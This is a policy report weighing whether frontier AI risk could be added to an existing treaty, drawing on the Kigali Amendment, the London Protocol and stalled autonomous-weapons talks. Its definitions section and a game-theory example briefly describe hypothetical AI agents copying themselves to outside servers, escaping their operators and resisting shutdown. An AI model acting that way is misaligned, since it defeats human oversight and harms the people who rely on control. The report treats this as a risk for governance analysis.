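# Frontier AI Risk and the Conditions for Attaching a New Problem to an Existing Treaty

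## Attaching a new problem to an existing treaty, and the example of HFCs

States that face a new international problem can write a new treaty or add the problem to an existing one. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, took the second course in October 2016. Meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, they agreed to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that do not harm ozone but warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment is a well-documented case of a treaty being extended to a problem its drafters did not have in mind, so it is a useful comparison when considering whether an existing treaty could cover the risks of advanced AI.

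In this comparison, a regime is a treaty or standing arrangement together with its rules, bodies and decision procedures. The ozone regime, for example, consists of the Vienna Convention of 1985, the Montreal Protocol, their secretariat, several expert panels, a fund and a yearly Meeting of the Parties. When governments ask an existing regime to take on a new problem, the regime is the host regime and the problem is the guest issue. Attachment means bringing the guest issue under the host's rules by amendment, protocol, list entry or decision of the members. Partial attachment means bringing in only the part of the problem that fits. States might, for example, add the chips that train AI models to an existing export-control list without regulating the models.

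If the problem is climate change, the Kigali Amendment attached only part of it to the ozone treaties. HFCs account for about 2 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions, according to *Kigali*, an overview by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that services those treaties. Carbon dioxide remained under the climate treaties.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Frontier AI risk is the risk of large-scale harm from misuse of these systems, loss of human control over them, or their military use. Misuse would include a criminal group using a model to shut down a region's water supply. Humans would lose control of an agent if it copied itself to outside servers and kept working after its operators tried to stop it. The clearest military danger is in early warning,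 where an AI system that a state relies on to read its radar could mistake a satellite launch for an attack, and commanders could fire before anyone checked.

### Three generations of refrigerant

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use in the 1930s as a safe replacement for toxic and flammable refrigerants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 three other scientists published evidence of a recurring hole in it over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. *Montreal Protocol at 30* (Birmpili, 2018), a history from inside the Ozone Secretariat, reports that at that point alternatives to CFCs either did not exist or looked too expensive, and that some of the main industries opposed any controls.

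As industry phased out CFCs, it moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which destroy roughly 1 to 10 per cent as much ozone, and then to HFCs, which destroy none. Legal Planet's *Cutting HFCs under the Montreal Protocol* (2016) gives the example of air conditioners in American cars, which used CFC-12 before 1995 and have used HFC-134a since. The switch also helped the climate, because HFCs warm it less than the CFCs they replaced.

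HFC consumption was rising by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing note for the tenth anniversary. The note attributes this mainly to the need to replace the CFCs and HCFCs that states were phasing out under the Protocol. The parties had therefore largely created the HFC problem themselves by keeping their commitments. HFCs accounted for only 1 or 2 per cent of human-caused heating at the time, but Legal Planet cites projections that the share would reach about 20 per cent by 2050 without controls.

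### Who objected, and what changed their minds

The Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs under the Protocol in 2009, as The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) recounts. Many developing countries opposed the idea that year. India wanted to deal with the HCFC phase-out first, according to CEEW, a research institute in New Delhi. For years afterwards, China, India and Brazil jointly resisted even opening negotiations, although most parties wanted them.

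Their stated objection was that HFCs do not deplete ozone and so belonged under the climate treaties. Down To Earth's *Montreal Protocol* reports that India's delegate told one session, "Clearly, the amendment does not belong under this forum," and that Kuwait and Saudi Arabia supported him.

Money was at least as important. Business Standard reported that India was delaying, partly so that government and industry could work out the cost of switching while the alternatives got cheaper, and partly to keep HFCs as a bargaining chip for the 2015 Paris climate talks. India had reason to worry about cost. Szabo, in *India in HFC talks U-turn but "asking for a lot", say experts*, cites a UN estimate that moving away from HFCs could cost poorer countries more than $3 billion, when rich countries had pledged about $500 million.

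The coalition broke up slowly. China and Brazil showed flexibility first, at a meeting where India unexpectedly backed away from commitments made by its prime minister, Manmohan Singh, according to *Mixed Signals and Missed Opportunities*, a somewhat exasperated account by NRDC, an American environmental group that wanted the amendment. After a joint statement by Singh's successor, Narendra Modi, and President Obama, both India and China stopped opposing discussion. In April 2015 India submitted its own amendment, which would have let developing countries wait until 2031 to freeze their HFC use. Down To Earth called it unambitious and noted that it had little support even among other developing countries. Still, India was now arguing about dates rather than whether the Protocol was the right place to address HFCs.

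CEEW attributes the country's change of position to changed market conditions at home and abroad. NRDC pointed out during the talks that China, the European Union, Japan, Australia and the United States had all committed since 2013 to stricter domestic HFC controls. A country that kept building HFC equipment would have had fewer places to sell it, so the value of holding out was falling whether or not an amendment passed.

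Concessions also helped secure agreement. Down To Earth reported that at the 2015 meeting in Dubai, India got language on intellectual property into the text, Saudi Arabia won an exemption for very hot countries, Argentina obtained flexibility in implementation, and the African group secured attention to countries that use small volumes of HFCs. The parties also gave themselves a mandate to agree on an amendment in 2016. Birmpili also stresses the method of negotiation, in which delegates worked through a long list of technical problems before anyone negotiated treaty language, and professional mediators ran workshops where people could speak without defending a national position.

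The deal was still in doubt in the final week. The parties "went to the brink and back", in the words of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2016), before they settled at 6:54 on a Saturday morning. India brought its freeze forward from 2031 to 2028. India, the Gulf states, Iran, Iraq and Pakistan received a slower schedule than other developing countries. The official reason is that some alternatives to HFCs work less well in high temperatures. Legal Planet argues that these were neither the poorest countries nor the hottest, and that the best explanation is that they were the most willing to oppose the deal. The bargaining record fits that explanation, though the technical problem was also real. Either way, a few years' delay for ten countries did little damage to the global goal.

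Firms' positions depended on what they sold. Opponents of quick cuts argued that action could wait because HFCs leave the atmosphere within years or decades, and one organisation circulated a pamphlet citing the gases' tiny share of warming in 2002, before their use had grown nearly tenfold. Makers of substitutes stood to gain from quick cuts. Durwood Zaelke, a long-time advocate of the amendment, says in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest, because they could see when the market for the old chemicals would shrink. This is an advocate's account given ten years later, but the incentive is clear, since a legal deadline for the old product creates demand for the new one. India's insistence on intellectual property suggests that buyers also foresaw this demand and expected to pay for patents.

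### How the amendment works

The parties found a legal answer to the jurisdictional objection in the Vienna Convention, the Protocol's framework treaty. The Convention obliges them to protect human health and the environment against adverse effects, and its scope includes changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The parties also left HFCs within the climate regime, which shows that a problem can be attached to one treaty while others still cover it. Existing commitments under the UN climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol still apply to HFCs, according to the treaty text printed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024).

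There was also a practical argument for using the Montreal Protocol. The climate treaties cover emissions, which for refrigerants means leaks from millions of machines. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments limit production and consumption (production plus imports, minus exports), which are far easier to count. Restricting supply was feasible because substitutes already existed for many uses.

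Parties can change the Protocol by amendment or by adjustment. An amendment adds new substances or new kinds of obligation, and it binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment changes the schedule for substances the treaty already controls. It needs no ratification and binds every party to which those controls apply. The Protocol did not yet control HFCs in 2016, so adding them required an amendment, which took effect on 1 January 2019 after the necessary 20 ratifications. The parties can now tighten the HFC limits by adjustment, as they have done repeatedly for earlier chemicals, and Legal Planet expected them to do so.

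The amendment added an annex of 18 HFCs, each with a number for its warming effect over a century relative to carbon dioxide. The number is 675 for HFC-32, 1,430 for HFC-134a and 14,800 for HFC-23. Governments multiply the tonnes of each gas by its number and add up the results, so a country can meet its limit by using less gas or by switching to gases that cause less warming.

Each country's limit is a percentage of its own baseline. For most developed countries, the baseline is average HFC consumption in 2011–2013 plus 15 per cent of an older HCFC baseline, an allowance for users who had not yet switched from HCFCs. A country that averaged 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in HFCs and had an HCFC baseline of 40 million tonnes would have a baseline of 100 + 0.15 × 40 = 106 million tonnes. It could consume 60 per cent of that (63.6 million tonnes) each year from 2024 to 2028,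 and 15 per cent (15.9 million tonnes) each year from 2036.

| | Most developed countries | Most developing countries, including China | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC baseline years | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze at baseline | none | 2024 | 2028 |
| Cuts below baseline | 10% (2019), 40% (2024), 70% (2029), 80% (2034) | 10% (2029), 30% (2035), 50% (2040) | 10% (2032), 20% (2037), 30% (2042) |
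| Final cut | 85% (2036) | 80% (2045) | 85% (2047) |

Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan have a slightly more generous baseline and smaller early cuts. Earlier controls had also given developing countries more time, but the parties had never before divided developed and developing countries into two groups each.

The Protocol already had almost everything else the amendment needed. The expert panels that had assessed ozone-depleting chemicals took on HFCs, as did the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries have paid the added costs of compliance in poorer ones since 1991. Governments extended their import and export licences to HFCs. From 2033, provided 70 parties have ratified the amendment, they must stop trading HFCs with states outside it, which gives those states a reason to join. Birmpili observes that the amendment widened the Protocol's mandate but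 stayed within the same industrial sectors, and so did not strain its institutions. Cooling equipment and heat pumps produced 91 per cent of HFC emissions in 2020.

### Results after ten years

By July 2026, 173 of the Protocol's 198 parties, representing over 92 per cent of the world's population, had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to the draft note by the Ozone Secretariat. Iran had still not ratified it in November, and Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026) reports that Iran's representative blamed the delay on US and Israeli attacks on the country's infrastructure. All but one of the developed parties met their first targets, and almost all the developing countries with a 2024 freeze kept to it.

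World production and consumption of HFCs both peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries the peak came in 2022, before any limit applied to them. The Secretariat counts this as a significant achievement, and it may be one. But most of those countries had 2020–2022 as their baseline years, and a higher baseline means a higher permanent limit. They therefore had a reason to buy heavily in those years, and part of the later fall could be importers using up stock.

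The Secretariat projects that the schedule will prevent emissions of more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050, which would avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The Indian Express reports the range in the UN-backed scientific assessment as 0.3 to 0.5°C. These projections depend on how fast HFC use would have grown without the schedule, and several of the largest users had begun to restrict the gases before 2016.

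The parties met again in Kigali in November 2026, with mixed results. They gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, but only $360 million of that is new money; the rest is carried over. The Fund received $965 million for the previous three years, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Protocol's own technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 to $1.69 billion, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports, so the package covers between 41 and 57 per cent of it. The Ozone Secretariat described the support as adequate, but EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that many delegates disagreed.

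Measurement is the other weak point. HFC-23 is mostly an unwanted by-product of making other gases, and since 2020 parties have had to destroy it as far as practicable. Yet atmospheric readings still do not match the emissions governments report. In response, the November meeting encouraged parties to share data voluntarily and asked for more scientific analysis. It reached no decision on new regional monitoring stations, or on better licensing and measures against illegal trade.

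Two years after the amendment, Birmpili left open whether the Protocol's way of governing could work outside environmental policy. Frontier AI would be a hard test of that. The negotiators of 2016 had a short list of gases, one dominant industry, substitutes for many uses and a fund with 25 years' practice in paying for this kind of change. Eight conditions bear on how far frontier AI resembles HFCs in the respects that mattered. Five concern the problem itself, and three concern its fit with a particular treaty.

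## The conditions for success and how they are scored

Eight conditions help explain why countries could add HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. The list draws on several works about environmental treaties, none of which proposes all eight, and on the bargaining record of the Kigali Amendment. Five conditions describe the guest issue, meaning the problem being added, and most of them would also matter for a new treaty. The other three describe how well the guest issue fits a particular host treaty, so the same problem can suit one treaty and not another.

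### Conditions on the problem

The states and firms that matter must be able to afford restraint. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta argued in *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994) that a government's position on an environmental treaty depends largely on how badly the problem hurts its country and how much it would cost to stop. India's objections to HFC controls were mostly about cost. Restraint has to be affordable for the states that could block the deal or undo it from outside, but not for every state. Where the cost is too high for those states, money or a longer schedule can offset part of it.

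The host must also be able to revise its rules as fast as the problem changes. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation in 1987, argues in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1998) that the Montreal Protocol worked partly because its drafters expected to revise it regularly as the science and technology changed. This condition fits a little awkwardly among the five because it depends on the host as well as the problem, but the problem determines how fast the rules must change. A treaty that takes seven years to amend may work for a gas whose chemistry never changes but fail for a product that firms redesign every year.

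Governments need to agree on evidence of harm, but that evidence can be incomplete. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. Benedick gives much of the credit to scientists and diplomats working closely together, which made it harder for each delegation to rely on its own version of the facts.

There must be a control point that governments can count and that stays in few hands. This condition comes mainly from the design of the ozone treaties, which limit production and trade rather than leaks. Counting and concentration are separate requirements, because inspectors could easily count the barrels in one garage but could not visit every garage in the country. If a technology spreads, a control point that works today may stop working within the life of the treaty.

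Finally, negotiators must be able to define the rule's scope clearly enough for a customs officer or a judge to tell what it covers. The Kigali Amendment lists 18 gases. A list is clear but goes out of date. The alternative is a general-purpose criterion, which prohibits items based on their intended purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with toxic chemicals. This criterion also covers future inventions, but it leads to arguments about intent.

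### Conditions on the pairing

The new problem should share a cause with the one the treaty already covers, or be linked to it by a negative spillover, meaning that cooperation on one problem makes the other worse. HFCs were linked to ozone depletion in both ways, because the industries that used ozone-depleting chemicals also used HFCs, and phasing out those chemicals increased demand for HFCs. The argument about spillovers comes from political science and is explained further below.

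The host treaty's tools must act on the causes of the new problem. Birmpili observes that the Kigali Amendment stayed within the same industrial sectors, which supports this condition. Licences and production limits that had worked for CFCs could work for HFCs because HFCs came from similar plants and passed through similar ports. A treaty could have a valid legal claim to a problem but no tools for addressing it beyond reporting requirements.

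The last condition, power, is that the host's mandate, membership and decision rule must let the necessary states act. A host cannot regulate the main producers if they are not members. Even if they are, it may be unable to regulate anyone under a consensus rule, because any one member can block a decision. The Kigali record supports all three parts, since opponents spent years disputing the mandate, and a few large states delayed negotiations that most parties wanted.

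### Why negative spillovers favour integration

The spillover condition is based on Johnson and Urpelainen (2012). *A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation* asks when states prefer to govern two problems together and when they prefer separate regimes. In its model, two groups of states disagree about which problem matters more. Cooperation on one problem can help with the other (a positive spillover) or hinder it (a negative spillover). Johnson and Urpelainen argue that only negative spillovers push states towards integration, whereas the conventional view was that both kinds do.

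In a hypothetical example, one group cares about ozone and the other about climate, and each gains 10 units from cooperation on its own problem. A joint regime would reduce each group's gain by 1, through slower bargaining and unwelcome compromises. If the ozone group's policy pushes industry towards a gas that does 4 units of damage to the climate group's goals, separate regimes leave the ozone group with 10 and the climate group with 6.

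In a joint regime, the ozone group could choose a cleaner substitute at an extra cost of 1. It would end up with 8, and the climate group with 9. The climate group would gain 3 from the reduced harm and the ozone group would lose 2, so any payment between 2 and 3 from the climate group to the ozone group would leave both better off than before.

If the spillover is positive, the ozone policy adds 4 to the climate group's goals instead. With separate regimes, the ozone group has 10 and the climate group has 14. Joining would reduce these to 9 and 13, because the climate group already gets the 4 without joining and the joint regime would take 1 from each group.

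In the example, however, a joint regime could get the ozone group to do more to help the climate group, with the climate group paying for it. Integration would be worthwhile if the extra help was worth more than the cost of providing it and running the joint regime. The argument about positive spillovers is therefore strongest where the helpful policy is already close to what its supporters would do for their own reasons.

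Johnson and Urpelainen test the theory on environmental regimes. Ozone and climate are the clearest case of a negative spillover, because substitutes for CFCs warm the planet. Climate and forests are another, because governments encouraged biofuels to cut emissions, and the demand gave farmers a reason to clear forest for palm oil. States brought forest protection into the climate regime through payments for reducing deforestation. The spillover between climate and desertification is mostly positive, since slower warming helps dry regions, and states kept a separate desertification convention. These cases fit the theory, but they are few and all come from environmental policy.

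The article came out in October 2012, when China, India and Brazil were still resisting talks on HFCs. The agreement four years later is what the theory would predict, but it only partly confirms the theory because the link between ozone and climate was already one of the article's cases.

The model also assumes that states want to cooperate on both problems to some extent, and addresses how they will organise that cooperation. If a state sees restraint itself as a loss, organising the restraint well gives it no reason to join. The model does not address whether states will put a joint regime inside an existing treaty or build a new one.

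### Why states try old institutions first

In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal examine how governments choose between old and new institutions. They assume that governments have too little time and information to compare every possible arrangement. Governments first use the institution that usually handles a problem. If that fails badly enough, they select another existing one, then try to change one, and create a new one only when the other options look inadequate. Each step tends to take more effort and have a less certain result than the one before.

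The HFC case follows this order fairly closely. Greenhouse gases were customarily handled under the climate treaties. Micronesia and Mauritius selected the Montreal Protocol instead, and the parties then had to change it, but they did not need to create anything new.

The sequence predicts what governments will try, not what will work. A government short of time may choose a poor host treaty because that treaty already has a secretariat and a meeting room. An attempt to attach a problem to a treaty is therefore weak evidence that the two fit.

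### Scoring HFCs

This report scores each condition as met, partly met or not met, and gives the evidence and a date for each score. The date is needed because scores can change. For HFCs, the condition of affordable restraint would have scored worse in 2009, when India was still phasing out the previous generation of gases, than in October 2016.

| Condition | HFCs, October 2016 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
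| Affordable restraint | Met | Substitutes existed for many uses; a fund and later deadlines helped the states with most to lose |
| Revision as fast as the problem | Met | The amendment took seven years, but the gases stayed the same, and parties can tighten limits without ratification |
| Agreed evidence of harm | Met | Parties accepted a warming value for each gas |
| Countable control point in few hands | Met | Governments count production and trade; HFC-23, mostly a by-product, is the exception |
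| Definable scope | Met | 18 named gases |
| Shared cause or negative spillover | Met | Ozone controls increased demand for HFCs |
| Tools that act on the causes | Met | Existing licences, production limits and funding applied to the same sectors |
| Mandate, membership and decision rule | Partly met | Nearly all states were members and 20 ratifications were enough, but a few objectors held up talks for years |

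Whether the HFC case meets the revision condition is debatable. At growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, HFC use would double in about five to seven years, so it could have doubled while diplomats debated whether to open negotiations. But the problem did not change in kind, since the molecules the parties listed in 2016 were the ones that had worried Micronesia in 2009.

The HFC case was bound to score well on this list, because much of the list comes from asking why that case succeeded. The table therefore shows what a good score looks like but does not test the conditions.

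### Scoring marine geoengineering

The London Protocol of 1996 is a harder case. It updates a 1972 convention against dumping waste at sea, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, services both treaties. The guest issue is marine geoengineering, meaning deliberate interventions in the ocean, usually to counter climate change, that could do serious harm. In ocean fertilisation, for example, a ship scatters iron or another nutrient to make plankton bloom. The plankton absorb carbon dioxide, and when they die, some of that carbon sinks with them.

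In 2008 the parties to the two treaties agreed that ocean fertilisation fell within their scope and that only legitimate scientific research should go ahead. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) describes the October 2013 amendment as an attempt to codify that approach. The amendment, set out in IMO's *Resolution LP.4(8)* (2013), forbids parties to allow matter to be placed in the sea for any geoengineering activity listed in a new annex, unless the listing provides for permits. The annex lists only ocean fertilisation and allows permits only for research. Regulators must refuse a proposal too poorly described to assess, and researchers may not profit directly from an experiment.

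IMO's explanatory web page *Marine geoengineering* wrongly describes the annex as a "positive list" of permitted methods. Under the treaty text, the new prohibition applies only to techniques listed in the annex.

Thirteen years later the amendment has no legal force. Two-thirds of the parties must accept it, and even then it will bind only those that accept it. University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* summarises the article that sets these terms. The Protocol had 43 parties when they adopted the amendment (PortNews, 2013), so 29 acceptances would have been enough. By late 2025 it had 55, which raised the threshold to 37. IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting* (2025) gives the same figure for another amendment under the same rule.

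Nine states have accepted the amendment, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol*. The United Kingdom was first, in 2016. Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Estonia and Germany followed by March 2020. No other state accepted it until Australia did in October 2024, and Denmark and Croatia joined in May 2025. The amendment needed 29 acceptances when it was new and still needs 28 more, because the number required rises as states join the Protocol, and more states have joined the Protocol than have accepted the amendment.

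Ratification under this treaty seems to be slow whatever the subject, probably because few governments give it priority. A 2009 amendment that would let countries export carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed removes an obstacle for industry, yet it has only 15 acceptances, IEAGHG reports. Dislike of the geoengineering rules therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the slow ratification of the 2013 amendment. In 2019 the parties agreed to let states apply the 2009 amendment provisionally, and in 2025 they drew up a work plan to increase ratifications of both the Protocol and the 2013 amendment.

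The parties have moved faster through non-binding decisions. Their 2008 resolution and a 2010 framework for assessing research still apply while the amendment is pending. In October 2026 they adopted frameworks for research into ocean fertilisation and two further techniques, adding alkaline substances to seawater and sinking plant matter, according to PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026). These frameworks help governments decide case by case whether a project is real research. The regime therefore addresses the problem in practice, but still lacks the binding prohibition that the parties intended.

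| Condition | Marine geoengineering, late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable restraint | Partly met | The rules spare research, but commercial activity is growing and supporters of ocean carbon removal resist wider controls |
| Revision as fast as the problem | Not met | The 2013 amendment is still not in force, while new techniques keep arriving |
| Agreed evidence of harm | Partly met | Parties agree that serious harm is possible and that the effects are very uncertain |
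| Countable control point in few hands | Partly met | Regulators can license each placement at sea, but private companies are entering the field |
| Definable scope | Partly met | Ocean fertilisation has a definition; in 2025 the parties were still refining definitions of other techniques |
| Shared cause or negative spillover | Met | Efforts to slow climate change could damage the sea that the Protocol protects |
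| Tools that act on the causes | Met | The Protocol already regulates what people put into the sea |
| Mandate, membership and decision rule | Partly met | Parties accept the mandate, but there are only 55 of them and the amendment binds only states that accept it |

The score for evidence needs some explanation. According to IMO, the parties declared in 2023 that each of four techniques under review could have widespread, lasting or severe effects, and that considerable uncertainty remained. The Protocol takes a precautionary approach, so its parties may act without full certainty. The evidence was enough for them to adopt rules, but it may not be enough to persuade 28 more parliaments and cabinets that the matter is urgent.

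The dispute over cost is more about lost opportunities than money already invested. In October 2024 the parties considered a draft resolution to add more carbon-removal techniques to the annex. Ocean Visions, an American organisation that supports work on ocean carbon removal, urged them to take no action in its *Statement on Proposed Marine Geoengineering Resolution* (2024) and warned of a direct negative impact on work in the field. Columbia Law School reports that the meeting ended without concrete action. If ocean carbon removal works, restraint would mean losing some of its benefit to the climate, and a government might reasonably hesitate to give up the option before anyone knows whether it works.

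Marine geoengineering partly fits the spillover theory. A policy meant to help with one problem threatened another, and states brought it under an existing regime. But the theory is about whether states prefer integration, and the London Protocol shows that this preference can achieve little if they do not then ratify. The London amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of the parties to take effect, whereas the Kigali Amendment needed only 20 of nearly 200, and governments face no obvious penalty for waiting to ratify the London amendment.

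### What the scores cannot show

Two cases can illustrate the eight conditions but are too few to establish that success depends on them, because several explanations fit the cases equally well. HFCs and marine geoengineering differ in the ratification threshold, the number of parties, the maturity of the industry and the money available, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

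Selection bias is also a problem, because researchers write at length about agreements that succeeded, and Kigali is attractive partly because it worked. A list of conditions drawn from successes may include features that failed attempts had too. For example, IMO members have been trying to add greenhouse gas rules to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026) reports that the rules would cover ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 per cent of the sector's emissions. The plan has stalled even though its target is countable and clearly defined and the agency has 176 member states. Arab News, in *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*, attributes the delay to pressure from the United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia.

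The shipping rules would enter into force 16 months after adoption, whereas the London amendment bound nobody until enough states had ratified it. This difference may partly explain why states fought over the shipping rules before the vote but adopted the London amendment and then largely ignored it. Quick entry into force can make opponents fight harder at the start, so a decision rule that looks favourable may only move the obstruction to an earlier stage.

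The conditions also depend on one another. The London Protocol's ratification rule is a single defect, but it lowers the protocol's scores for both revision and decision rule. Cheaper substitutes can improve affordability and win over a reluctant state, which makes a consensus rule less dangerous. Better evidence can persuade a government to accept a cost it had refused.

This report does not add up the scores. A total would count some facts twice and weight every condition equally, though nobody has measured the weights and they probably differ from case to case. It would also hide fatal gaps, since a treaty that lacked the one country making most of the product could still score seven out of eight for a rule with almost no effect. It is more useful to know which conditions fail and whether states could fix them by choosing another host treaty or attaching a smaller part of the problem.

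## Economic and military benefits of frontier AI

Cheaper substitutes and a later deadline helped persuade India to accept limits on HFCs. Frontier AI is harder to give up because a government that forgoes a more capable model has to use a less capable one, whereas a factory can replace one refrigerant with another that cools about as well. If a rival continues to develop more capable models, that government also falls behind in intelligence, cyber operations and weapons. On this argument, the leading states will refuse any meaningful restraint, or accept it only after weakening the treaty that imposes it.

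The argument is incomplete, because states also restrain themselves when the alternative would hurt them badly enough. CFCs were such a case.

### When restraint pays

The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) reproduces a US government estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and yield more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were still well over $1 trillion if the United States had acted alone. These totals extend far into the future and depend on the value officials put on a life, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimates were far off.

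A two-state example has the same structure. Suppose each state's cuts cost it 1 unit and spare both states 10 units of harm each. If both cut, each gets 20 − 1 = 19. If only one cuts, it gets 10 − 1 = 9 and the other gets 10. If neither cuts, both get 0. Each state is 9 units better off if it cuts, whatever the other does, so neither needs much persuading to cut.

Suppose two states are deciding whether to keep developing more capable frontier AI models. Continuing is worth 10 to each. A state that continues alone also takes 5 from the other through military and commercial advantage. But each programme adds to the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states equally, such as an agent that escapes its operators and spreads across borders. Let L be each state's expected loss from one programme, which is the added probability of disaster multiplied by the damage. L is 10 if a programme adds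 a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, or a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000.

If both states continue, each gets 10 − 2L. If only one continues, it gets 15 − L and the other gets −5 − L. If both stop, each gets 0.

| Expected loss from one programme (L) | Both continue | Continue alone | Stop alone | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | −6 | 0 |
| 10 | −10 | 5 | −15 | 0 |
| 20 | −30 | −5 | −25 | 0 |

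When L is 1, a treaty to stop would make both states worse off. When L is 20, each state would stop for its own sake, as with CFCs. The difficult case is in between, such as when L is 10. Both states then prefer stopping together (0) to continuing together (−10), but each would do even better by continuing while the other stops (5), and neither wants to stop alone (−15). A treaty could help them only if each could check that the other had stopped.

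With these numbers, stopping together is worthwhile once L exceeds 5, and stopping alone is worthwhile once L exceeds 15. The second threshold is the value of continuing (10) plus the advantage over the rival (5). If the advantage were 20, the second threshold would rise to 30 and the first would stay at 5, so rivalry makes a deal harder to keep but no less worthwhile.

All these numbers are invented, and real governments would disagree about the value of L. If one government believes L is 10 and another believes it is 1, the first will badly want a treaty that the second has no reason to sign.

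### What governments and companies say

After the Asia-Pacific (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump said he was open to "reasonable" AI regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), an Epoch Times report. He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. At the summit, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology, the US broadcaster VOA reports, though he added that "we have to be careful".

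Trump gave no breakdown of the trillions, and the cost of restraint would depend on the rule. A limit on training new models would let companies keep selling the ones they already have, so it would sacrifice future gains but leave most current income alone. A limit that preserved military advantage would be harder to design. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right, slowing down would make the country less safe.

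Beijing has been less explicit. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports Trump's claim that Xi Jinping also wants regulation, but that is one leader's account of the other's views. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries do. A military with that goal would be at a serious disadvantage if it alone slowed its AI development.

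Some people in the industry and in Congress consider the shared harm much greater. Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer at Meta, warned in an essay published on 22 November that humanity might not keep control of systems far more capable than people. He urged researchers to leave the "default path", VOA reports. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development. Wang's essay shows that a senior executive at a leading company is concerned about loss of control, but it is weak evidence that the company would accept a limit. A firm that slowed down alone would be in the same position as the state in the table that stops alone.

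Armed forces already use AI on a large scale. The United States and Israel have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, according to a Guardian report relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*. In September 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. It is unclear how much of this depends on frontier models rather than older software, but there is clearly demand for faster targeting.

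### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have already tried to attach one military use of AI, lethal autonomous weapons, to an existing treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, through separate protocols for particular weapons. Lethal autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if an operator watches its camera feed and orders each shot.

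In 2013 the parties authorised an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, and such meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. More formal talks began in 2017. By 2021 a majority of the 125 parties wanted curbs, but the review conference that December produced only a vague statement, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. NDTV's *US Rejects "Killer Robots" Agreement; Proposes Code Of Conduct At UN* reports that just before the conference, the United States rejected a binding instrument and proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block negotiations.

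In 2023 the parties gave their experts the more concrete task of drafting elements of an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. The experts spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years. Much of the argument was about how to describe human control. In 2025 Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia called it subjective, and the United States said that the law of war did not require it.

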